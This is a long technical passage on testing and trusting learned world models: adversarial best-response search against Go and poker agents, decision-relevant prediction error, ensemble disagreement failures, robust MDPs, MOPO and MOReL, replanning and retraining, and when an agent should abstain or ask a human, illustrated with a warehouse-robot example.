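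In practice, an agent can fall short of the condition and still contain a good model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, yet the researchers recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. But a small average error can hide a large error about one transition, which an opponent or a planner may seek out.

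An accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, since the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The random-walk taxi model contained a good map but still made illegal turns when it lost track of its position. KataGo has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, but its estimates of who is winning can be wrong.

The theorem also assumes a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If two quantities always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. But if something outside the usual process changes one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause to predict whether the other will change too.

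## Finding hidden failures before they matter

Ordinary use did not reveal KataGo's weakness against rings or how poorly some taxi models had learned the map. Researchers found both failures by choosing test cases that rarely come up in ordinary matches or trips. Testers can look for such failures in several ways, which differ in how much access they need to the system and its environment, and in how much a good result proves.

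### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Nobody can compute an exact best response for Go or full no-limit hold'em, and local best response relies on poker-specific rules of thumb. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent against the strategy being tested. Because that strategy stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good reply.

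Approximate best response (ABR) combines a neural network with the kind of tree search that KataGo uses. In a game with hidden cards, ABR also needs the target's strategy, which it uses to work out how likely each hidden hand is given the target's actions. It samples hands from that distribution as it searches. In Leduc hold'em, ABR with a neural network won 86% as much as an exact best response against a player who acts at random.

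The researchers then tried ABR in heads-up hold'em on three simple strategies whose weakness they could calculate exactly. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand, added over the two seats. (The paper's text describes the game as no-limit, but the table's caption and exact values match limit hold'em.)

| Target's strategy | ABR | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
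| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Act at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is correct against a player who always calls. ABR looks further ahead, which helps against the random player. Each method underestimated one target by about a third, so a tester who can run both should keep the higher figure.

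The higher figure is still only a lower bound. If a search finds the reply $\hat\sigma_2$, then

$$v^* - u_1(\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2) \le \varepsilon(\sigma_1)$$

because exploitability depends on the most damaging reply of all, and $\hat\sigma_2$ may not be that reply. A search that wins 5 points more than the value of the game proves an exploitability of at least 5. A search that wins nothing extra leaves every possibility open.

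In chess, ABR learned to beat an early version of a program but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that ABR never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions were far from perfect, since even the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

In Go, ABR learned to beat a strong program no matter how much that program searched, although it needed more training when the program searched more. But the exploit depended on the computer scoring rules, which counted dead stones left on the board. The program passed while its opponent's dead stones were still there and lost, whereas human players would have removed them and given the program the win. A tester who finds an exploit still has to judge whether it would matter in actual use.

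Training an attacker also takes a lot of computation. The board-game experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. In Leduc hold'em, ABR took 150 seconds to approximate a result that an exact calculation produces in 30 millionths of a second, so ABR is useful only where the exact calculation is impossible.

### Prediction error and planning success

Developers of world models more often measure prediction error, the average squared difference between what a model predicts and what happens. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested whether this error distinguishes successful plans from failed ones in Push-T, a simulation in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position.

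They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, progressively further from the training data: expert play from the training set, new expert play, random play, and random play with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models they examined this way, so a tester could not have reliably told from the error alone which plans would fail.

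They also changed one visual feature at a time and measured how often planning succeeded.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Pusher's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Changing the background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, but it cut success by at least half in all three models. Other changes did less harm, and PLDM coped fully with a pusher of a different shape. Maes and colleagues conclude that the failures come more from unfamiliar inputs than from the size of the error. The overlap might also occur because a small error about a relevant detail can ruin a plan, while a large error about an irrelevant one has no effect.

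### Errors that change the decision

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested that explanation in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six of them matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and six are distractions. Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), counts only the errors that matter:

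$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the model's prediction of the $j$-th number after $t$ steps, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value, and $H$ is the number of steps predicted. The weight $w_j$ is zero for the distractions.

The researchers built 48 models by adding chosen amounts of noise to perfect predictions. Two had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had all its noise in the distractions and reached the goal 97% of the time, while the second had most of its noise in the numbers that matter and reached it 37% of the time. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean success always falls as the error rises.

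Much of this follows from the design, since the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. DRPE did worse on models that had learned from data. Among seven of these, total error and DRPE each had a correlation of +0.43 with success, though a useful error measure should have a negative one. The model with the lowest DRPE reached the goal only 4% of the time. Another model, trained on random play, had small average errors but never reached the goal. Its training data rarely included the agent picking up the key, and it never learned to predict that event.

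DRPE also requires the tester to know what matters. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight went to distractions, and the measure became no better than total error. What matters also depends on the task. Noise in a colour signal did no harm until the researchers made that colour indicate which of two goals was safe. The success rate then fell from 97% to 82%.

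### Locating the fault

A different definition avoids choosing features. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, return a simulator to the same state again and again and try a different sequence of actions each time. Let $d_j$ be the predicted outcome of sequence $j$ minus the real outcome as the model encodes it, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these differences over all $K$ sequences. The error then splits into two parts:

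$$\frac{\|d_1\|^2+\dots+\|d_K\|^2}{K} = \|\bar d\|^2 + \frac{\|d_1-\bar d\|^2+\dots+\|d_K-\bar d\|^2}{K}$$

The first part is a shift common to all the sequences. The second is the error about how their outcomes differ.

Suppose two actions would move a block to positions 0 and 2, and the goal is at 10. A model that predicts 5 and 7 has a mean squared error of 25, but an agent using it still picks the better action because both predictions are too high by the same amount. Another model predicts 2 and 0. Its mean squared error is only 4, but the error is entirely in the difference between the actions, which it reverses, so the agent picks the worse one. An error shared by both predictions can also lead to the wrong choice if the goal is at 2. The first model then predicts that both actions will overshoot, and the agent picks the one that actually moves the block to 0.

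Min and colleagues compared four types of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences per state. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with a fifth model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so a tester can't assume which part matters.

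The same simulator runs can show where a fault is. The researchers rank the 300 sequences by how close the predicted outcome is to the goal, then by how close the model's encoding of the real outcome is, and compare both rankings with the physical distances. If the ranking from real outcomes is poor, the fault is in the representation or in how the model measures distance to the goal. If that ranking is good but the one from predictions is poor, the fault is in the prediction. If both are good and the agent still fails, the planner's search is the likely cause.

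For LeWorldModel, using real outcomes instead of predictions raised the rank correlation with physical distance from 0.46 to 0.98 on a jointed-arm task and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T. Prediction errors were therefore a large part of the problem on both tasks. On a cube task, the correlation was close to zero with either predictions or real outcomes, so better prediction alone would not have helped.

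These diagnoses have not yet led to reliably better planning. Min and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel in several ways, and one version's error about differences on the arm task fell by 8.4%. Its success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the change, −8.1 to 3.5, includes zero.

Recorded data can't replace experiments that try different actions from the same state. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that a hidden cause may influence both the recorded actions and what the camera shows. A model can then fit the records while attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error won't reveal the mistake.

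### Disagreement among models

Prediction error is known only after the agent has acted, so a planner also needs a warning beforehand. A common warning is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The models should disagree more where data is thin. Planners use this disagreement to penalise doubtful plans or to stop a prediction early.

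The warning fails when the models share a mistake. Suppose two models guide the warehouse robot, and neither can distinguish smooth boxes from rough ones. After training on mostly smooth boxes, one predicts a success rate of 0.83 and the other 0.81. When a rough box arrives, the true rate $q$ is 0.1. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two predictions and $\bar q$ is their average, then

$$\tfrac12\left[(q_1-q)^2+(q_2-q)^2\right] = (\bar q-q)^2 + \tfrac12\left[(q_1-\bar q)^2+(q_2-\bar q)^2\right]$$

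With these numbers, the equation becomes 0.5185 = 0.5184 + 0.0001. Disagreement measures only the last term. A hundred more models with the same camera would not help, but a single model that had learned to use texture would. It would predict about 0.1, and the gap of 0.7 would be an obvious warning.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this kind of failure on Push-T. Their ensemble had three predictors that shared one fixed image encoder. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which does not affect how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

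The shared encoder was not the whole cause, because a simple classifier could partly detect the slippery floor from the encoded images. The predictors did not use this evidence. Replacing the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, which removes motion, barely changed their errors. In training, the block had moved only when pushed, and always with the same friction, so its past motion had added almost no information. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve this, although they did not test one. Their predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, but that model did not use motion either.

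Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined sequence. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with long sequences in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn inside their own world models. The imagined sequences tended to drift back towards familiar situations, where the ensemble agreed again even though the prediction no longer matched reality. When those situations were good ones, the model overestimated rewards. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift over 50 steps, so it may depend on the type of model.

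A simpler signal did respond to the slippery floor, where the gap between each prediction and the image that followed roughly doubled. This signal arrives one step late, so it is useful only when the agent can recover from a bad step.

### Testing whether a merger was justified

A tester can also ask directly whether the situations a model merges belong together. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, calls a representation adequate if the agent loses nothing by relying on it. For a single decision, and with rewards in place of Huang's losses, the cost of merging is

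$$L = \sum_G\left[\sum_{h\in G} p(h)\max_a u(h,a) - \max_a\sum_{h\in G} p(h)\,u(h,a)\right]$$

where $G$ is a group of merged situations, $p(h)$ the probability of situation $h$, and $u(h,a)$ the average reward for action $a$ there. The cost is zero exactly when all the situations in each group that can occur share a best action.

For the warehouse robot, gripping a smooth box is worth 0.8 on average, gripping a rough one is worth −0.8, and refusing a box is worth 0. If 90% of boxes are smooth, a robot that could tell them apart would average 0.72. With the merged model, the robot always grips and averages 0.64, so merging lowers the average by 0.08. With equal numbers of each kind, the loss is 0.4. If every box in the test is smooth, there is no loss, and the merged model passes even though it will fail as soon as rough boxes arrive.

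When decisions span several steps, sharing a best action is not enough to justify merging two situations, because they can differ in value, as the two rooms did.

Testing for adequacy can itself cause losses. Huang assumes a finite list of candidate environments and known probabilities for each observation in each environment. The lowest expected loss then grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, so reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.25% doubles that loss. If two candidates call for opposite verdicts but produce the same observations under every available test, no amount of testing can show which verdict is correct.

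Another test checks the Markov property, which holds if the past doesn't improve predictions made from the current merged state. The merger fails this test if boxes arrive in batches of one kind, because the robot's last success or failure helps predict the next, but it passes if they arrive in random order. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds this requirement into training, using one network to infer the action from successive states and another to distinguish real pairs of successive states from false ones.

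Whether a test reveals a hidden failure also depends on how the agent behaves during the test. *Bad Habits* (2023) argues that states that look alike under one policy may need different treatment once the agent leaves that policy's usual paths.

### When an agent can trust its model

When a plan fails, the record may not show whether the world model was wrong or the agent used it badly. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of passive observation can always separate the two, because the answer may depend on actions the agent never tried. In their experiments, a method limited to the record identified the cause 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Targeted tests of the untried actions raised this to 100%.

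They propose a narrower question, which is whether the evidence supports one particular change of plan. Let $\pi_0$ be the agent's usual policy, $\pi_1$ the one that the model recommends, $J$ the true value of a policy and $\hat J$ its value in the model. If the model's error is at most $e_0$ for the first and $e_1$ for the second, then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_0) \ge \hat J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi_0)-e_1-e_0$$

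If the model predicts a gain of 3 and each error is at most 1, the real gain is at least 1, and the agent can switch policies. If each error could be 2, the agent keeps its usual policy and gathers more evidence. The model may still be right, but nobody has yet shown that it is accurate enough for this choice.

In small artificial worlds with 16 states, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter language model on choosing software functions. The language model succeeded on 69% of the tasks by itself, 23% when it always followed the world model's suggestions, and 78% when it followed only suggestions that passed a calibrated version of the rule.

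The error limits are hard to find. One version of the rule estimates them from earlier cases and assumes that new cases will be similar, which might not be true on a slippery floor. Confirming a gain half as large also takes about four times as much evidence.

### What each result shows

| Method | What the tester needs | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
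| Trained opponent | Many games against a fixed strategy, often with access to its probabilities | A real weakness of at least this size | Weaknesses that the search missed |
| Average prediction error | Recorded outcomes | The model is wrong about something | Whether the remaining errors affect decisions |
| Decision-relevant error | Knowledge of what matters, or a simulator that can return to the same state | Errors that can change the choice of action | Rare events, other tasks and untried actions |
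| Ensemble disagreement | Several models, but no outcomes | Unfamiliar inputs or too little data | Errors that the models share |
| Test of merged situations | A way to tell the situations apart from outside the model | A distinction that the model should keep | Situations missing from the test |
| Limit on error for one decision | A trustworthy error limit | Too little evidence to act | Whether the limit still holds in new conditions |

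Several good results prove little if they all come from the same data. In the warehouse, the low prediction error, the close agreement between models and the successful test of merged boxes could all be due to the boxes being smooth. A fourth test on smooth boxes would add almost no evidence, and a single delivery of rough boxes could still overturn all three results.

Tests are more useful together when each gives information the others don't. A tester can have the planner find the plans its model rates most highly, since these are the most likely to exploit an error, and run them in a simulator or under supervision. If a plan fails, ranking alternative actions from the same state can show whether to correct the representation, the predictions or the search. Testing situations that the model treats as the same can then identify the distinction it is missing. After the repair, the tester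 needs to search again, because fixing known failures can leave others. KataGo's defences, for example, stopped the attacks it was trained against but still lost to new ones.

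## Limiting the damage when the model is known to be wrong

A test can show that a model is wrong long before anyone can repair it, and the agent may have to act in the meantime. The agent can plan for the worst model that might be true, avoid situations that its model describes poorly, predict less far ahead, or ask for help. Each of these limits the damage only under certain conditions.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

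A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the goal as finding the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J_P(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $J_P(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is the true model. The planner in effect plays against an imaginary opponent, nature, that chooses the model after seeing the policy.

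The warehouse robot can again grip a box or refuse it, and refusing is worth 0. If a share $m$ of the boxes is smooth, gripping is worth $1.6m - 0.8$ on average, so the choice depends on which values of $m$ the designer includes.

| Shares of smooth boxes in the set | Worst value of gripping | Robust choice | Average result if 90% are smooth | Average result if 10% are smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
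| 90% only | 0.64 | Grip | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 70% to 95% | 0.32 | Grip | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 10% to 95% | −0.64 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the true model is in the set, the robot earns at least the worst-case amount that the planner calculated. With the middle set, this minimum is 0.32 per box, but the guarantee doesn't apply when the share of smooth boxes falls to 10%. The widest set covers this change, but the robot earns 0.64 less per box as long as the change doesn't happen.

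Designers often build the set from data. Grand-Clément shows that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. This result assumes that the data came from the same fixed environment the agent will face. For example, records from a warehouse full of smooth boxes can justify a narrow set that becomes wrong when the deliveries change.

The calculation is easy when the set gives a separate range for each probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes a method in which the planner gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns what is left to the worst outcomes first. Suppose an action can lead to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 to 0.4, a state worth 5 with probability 0.2 to 0.6, or a state worth 10 with probability 0.3 to 0.7. The minimums add up to 0.6.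 Of the remaining 0.4, the state worth 0 can take 0.3, and the state worth 5 takes the last 0.1. The action's worst-case value is then $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.5$. Its best-case value is 8. Repeating this step for every state and action, as in ordinary planning, gives a robust policy.

The ranges that Tagorti and colleagues used for merged states work the same way, so the worst case holds for any mix of those states the agent meets.

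### When the worst case is too pessimistic

When each state and action has its own range, the planner assumes the worst value for each independently, even if a single unknown fact determines all of them. Researchers call such sets rectangular, and *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes them as "quite conservative".

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this can matter. In effect, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers without knowing which one works. The working lever always leads to a reward of 1 on the next step, the other never does, and the agent then returns to the levers. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always chooses at random gets 2.37, while one that chooses at random once and then sticks to the working lever gets 4.29. But if the set lets each lever work or fail independently, it includes a world in which neither works. The guarantee then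 falls to 0, and learning from the first attempt doesn't help.

Treating the model's possible errors in different states as linked gives a better guarantee but makes planning harder. The best policy may depend on what happened earlier, and Grand-Clément proves that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

Another way to be less cautious is to use information about which models are likely. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. Historical records give a probability for each kind of weather, so the designer can look for a policy that is safe in, say, 99% of cases instead of all of them. This brings back some of the risk that robust planning was meant to remove, because the probabilities may be wrong.

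### Penalties for poorly modelled situations

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, apply pessimism to models learned from a fixed set of recorded data. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, lowers the reward wherever the model may be inaccurate. In a simple version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The planner then uses the reward

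$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,u(s,a)$$

An agent that ends up in the wrong state can lose at most the highest possible total reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is this maximum multiplied by $u$ and discounted by one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a possible error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.09, and a possible error of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.8, which is larger than any single reward.

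With these penalties, a policy's value in the model can't exceed its real value. The planner also does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If $C(\pi)$ is the total discounted penalty that policy $\pi$ would collect in the model, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the planner chooses, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\,C(\pi)$$

One $C(\pi)$ is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model underestimating $\pi$ in the first place.

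MOReL blocks off uncertain regions instead of reducing the reward within them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains that it changes the model so that highly uncertain transitions lead to a state the agent can never leave. That state has a very low reward, so the planner avoids it.

Both guarantees require the uncertainty estimate to be valid. For MOPO, $u$ must never be smaller than the real error. In practice, both methods estimate uncertainty from an ensemble of models, whose predictions can agree and still be wrong. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, a penalty proportional to disagreement would have shrunk by about a quarter just as the model became less reliable.

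Pessimism also stops an agent from learning. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar box never learns which ones it can grip. Some older methods, such as R-Max, instead steer the agent towards uncertain regions, which makes sense in a simulator or wherever mistakes do little harm.

### Shorter horizons and frequent replanning

Model errors build up over a long plan, and the safe-horizon formula gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before a large reversal becomes possible. A designer can shorten the effective horizon by having the agent plan with a lower discount factor. Jiang and colleagues recommended this in 2015 for models learned from little data.

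The cost is that the agent neglects delayed rewards. Suppose it can have 1 now or 3 after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.05 and the agent waits. With 0.8, it is worth only 0.32, so the agent takes 1 immediately. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, planning with a factor $\gamma'$ when the true factor is $\gamma$ can lose up to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma'}$$

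even with a perfect model. For true and planning factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this is 90 out of a possible 100. A short horizon is therefore a good remedy only where the important consequences come soon.

An agent can also plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first and plan again from what it observes. An error in a late prediction then has little effect, because the agent replaces that prediction before acting on it. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured how much replanning helps DINO-WM, a world model that predicts encoded images. Their planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. Replanning raised its success rate from 54% to 76% on Push-T, from 24% to 68% on PointMaze, where a ball must cross a maze, and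 from 10% to 80% on Wall.

Replanning helps only if the agent can recover from the step it has just taken. Replanning can't undo a fall down the stairs, for example. If the model is wrong about the first step, each new plan may also begin with the same mistake.

### Retraining on the states that the planner visits

The "train-test gap" in the paper's title is the difference between how a world model learns and how a planner uses it. DINO-WM learns to predict the next state from recorded behaviour, but a planner may try actions very different from the recorded ones. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested two ways of retraining the model to close the gap.

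Their online method takes a start and a goal from a recorded trajectory and uses the planner to find actions in the model. It then runs these actions in the true simulator, records the resulting states, and retrains the model on this data. This resembles DAgger, a 2011 method in which a system that imitates an expert learns from the expert's corrections to its own behaviour.

The adversarial method needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it makes small changes to the encoded state and the action, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and then trains the model to predict the original outcome. This teaches the model to respond smoothly to small changes, which makes it easier for the planner to improve a plan gradually, but it adds no new information about the environment.

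The table shows average results over 50 trajectories, with replanning after every action. The first four rows are success rates. The last two rows are scores out of 100 for how closely the result matches the goal when a simulated arm pushes a rope or about a hundred small particles into position.

| Task | Original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | Original model with cross-entropy search |
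|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

After adversarial retraining, the fast planner did about as well as cross-entropy search, or better, on all six tasks, and the researchers report that it took a tenth of the time. Online retraining with 500 new trajectories helped on PointMaze, but with 6,000 it did not improve the success rate on Push-T.

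On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on the planner's actions than on recorded ones. Online retraining made the model more accurate on the planner's actions and closed this gap, as intended, but surprisingly didn't produce more successful plans. Adversarial training did, by making the model's predictions smoother, which suggests that the planner's difficulty in searching the model was a large part of the problem on this task.

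Retraining on planned behaviour also misses some of the model's errors. Trying the chosen plan shows whether the model overestimated it, but the planner never tries a better plan that the model wrongly rates as poor. The monopolist who misjudged demand was stuck for a similar reason.

The online method also assumes that a correct simulator exists. These experiments used the same simulator to supply the corrections and judge the results, so they don't show what would happen if the simulator were wrong about the real world. The 2026 survey *World Models*, by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, lists the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent challenges.

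### Whether subgame solving has a counterpart

Replanning resembles subgame solving because both start from the situation the agent has reached. But a poker program also switches to a finer model at that point, while a replanning robot normally uses the same model again. To copy the poker method in full, an agent would need four things that poker programs have.

| Requirement | Poker program | Warehouse robot | Software agent |
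|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for building a finer model | Yes | No | Only for systems it can copy and run |
| Zero-sum payoffs | Yes, with two players | No real opponent | Often not, when it deals with people |
| Values for what lies outside the subgame | Estimates from the blueprint | Learned estimates | Sometimes, if it can test the final result |
| A baseline to fall back on | The blueprint | A tested controller, or stopping | An existing procedure, or changing nothing |

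A poker program can restore every card and bet that its blueprint merged, because the rules specify them exactly. A robot whose model merges smooth and rough boxes needs new information to tell them apart, not more computation. It could use a camera that detects texture or touch the box lightly before gripping. MuZero plans in a model that it learned without being given the rules, and searching such a model more deeply repeats whatever errors it contains. A software agent can often test a command on a copy of a database before changing the original. The test is as good as exact rules for everything the copy includes, but it doesn't show how customers will react to the change.

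The robot gets some information from its own attempts. If boxes arrive in batches of one kind and 90% of batches are smooth, one failed grip lowers the probability of a smooth batch from 0.9 to 0.5. Gripping the next box is then worth 0, the same as refusing it. This update gives the robot a finer model of the current situation, but like unsafe subgame solving, it relies on old assumptions about how the situation arose. If only 10% of batches are now smooth, the probability after one failure is about 0.01, and gripping the next box is really worth −0.78.

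Poker is zero-sum, so whatever limits the opponent's winnings also limits the program's losses, and the safe methods can work entirely with the opponent's values. That approach fails when the other party has its own goals. Suppose a software agent can accept a deal that gives each side 5, or one that gives the agent 3 and the other side nothing. If the agent minimises the other side's payoff, it will choose the second deal and get 3 instead of 5.

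When no other party is involved, a designer can treat nature as the opponent, which turns the problem into a robust MDP. But replanning can then do harm in the same way as in Coin Toss. In essence, one of Grand-Clément's examples has an agent start at station A or B with equal probability, and an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects its earnings at both. At A, its best action earns $1-p$. At B, it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn $2p-1$ on average.

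An agent that plans for the worst case only after arriving at B will play safe, because the gamble could lose 1. Its average over both stations is then $(1-p)/2$, which is 0 in the worst case. An agent that plans in advance gambles half the time at B, and its average is

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\times\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is. The gamble pays off when $p$ is high, which is when station A pays little. Replanning at B throws away this insurance and lowers the guarantee from 0.25 to 0, although nobody is playing against the agent and its model of B is correct. Separate ranges for each state would avoid the conflict, but only by assuming from the start that $p$ could differ between the stations, which makes the guarantee 0 either way.

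**Values outside the subgame.** An agent that plans $H$ steps ahead needs to estimate the value of its final position. If its model is exact for those steps, no estimate is wrong by more than $\Delta$, and it acts optimally afterwards, the value of its chosen plan is within $2\gamma^H\Delta$ of the best, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five steps, this is about $1.2\,\Delta$. Brown and Sandholm could check their estimates in shortened poker games and found them accurate even when the abstraction produced poor strategies. A robot has no comparable check, and its estimates may be worst in the unfamiliar situations where it most needs a finer plan.

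**A baseline.** This requirement is the easiest to meet outside games. Suilen and colleagues describe a field called safe policy improvement, which uses recorded data to find a policy that is very likely to beat the one that produced the data. One way to do this is to choose the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline $\pi_b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \left[J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_b)\right]$$

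The worst-case improvement over the baseline can't be negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline, just as a poker program that uses Resolving can always repeat its blueprint. Comparing the two policies within each model also avoids needless caution. Suppose the baseline earns 5 in one environment and 1 in another, while a new policy earns 6 and 1.5. The new policy is better by at least 0.5 in both, even though its worst result is far below the baseline's best.

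If the true environment is outside the set, the new policy may be worse than the baseline. The baseline also stops protecting the agent once the agent can no longer return to it. For example, if the baseline is to change nothing, a software agent can't return to it after deleting the original files.

The closest counterpart to safe subgame solving is a software agent that tests its new plan on a faithful copy of the system, compares the result with that of the existing procedure, and can reverse the change. A robot can also use its existing procedure as a baseline, but it needs better sensors or new data to get a finer model.

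### Abstaining, asking and handing over

An agent that can't find a safe plan may still be able to do nothing, ask a question or hand the decision to someone else. These options have drawbacks too. A robot that refuses every box never misjudges a grip, but it moves no boxes and learns nothing about gripping them. Some agents, such as a car in fast traffic, can't stop safely. A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation, and may not notice a slippery floor any sooner than the robot did.

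The value of asking depends on how much the answer could improve the decision. If a person can tell the robot whether a box is smooth, the answer is worth exactly the value lost by merging the two kinds of box, which is 0.08 per box when 90% are smooth. The robot should ask whenever the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking.

But the robot has to calculate the value of an answer with the model that may be wrong. After the warehouse switches to 10% smooth boxes, always gripping earns −0.64 and an informed robot would earn 0.08, so an answer is worth 0.72. A robot that still assumes the old mix values it at 0.08, a ninth of the true figure, so it will never ask if each question reduces its reward by 0.1.

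A simple protection is to require some checks regardless of the output of the robot's model. If a person inspects a random 5% of boxes at a cost of 0.1 each, the average cost is 0.005 per box. Under the old mix, the inspector finds a rough box about once in every 200 boxes handled. After the switch, the inspector finds one about once in every 22, so the change soon becomes obvious. Random checks are much less effective against rare dangers. If one box in 100,000 is explosive, inspecting 5% of boxes catches one only about once in every two million, and by then the robot will have handled about 19 other explosive boxes that nobody inspected.
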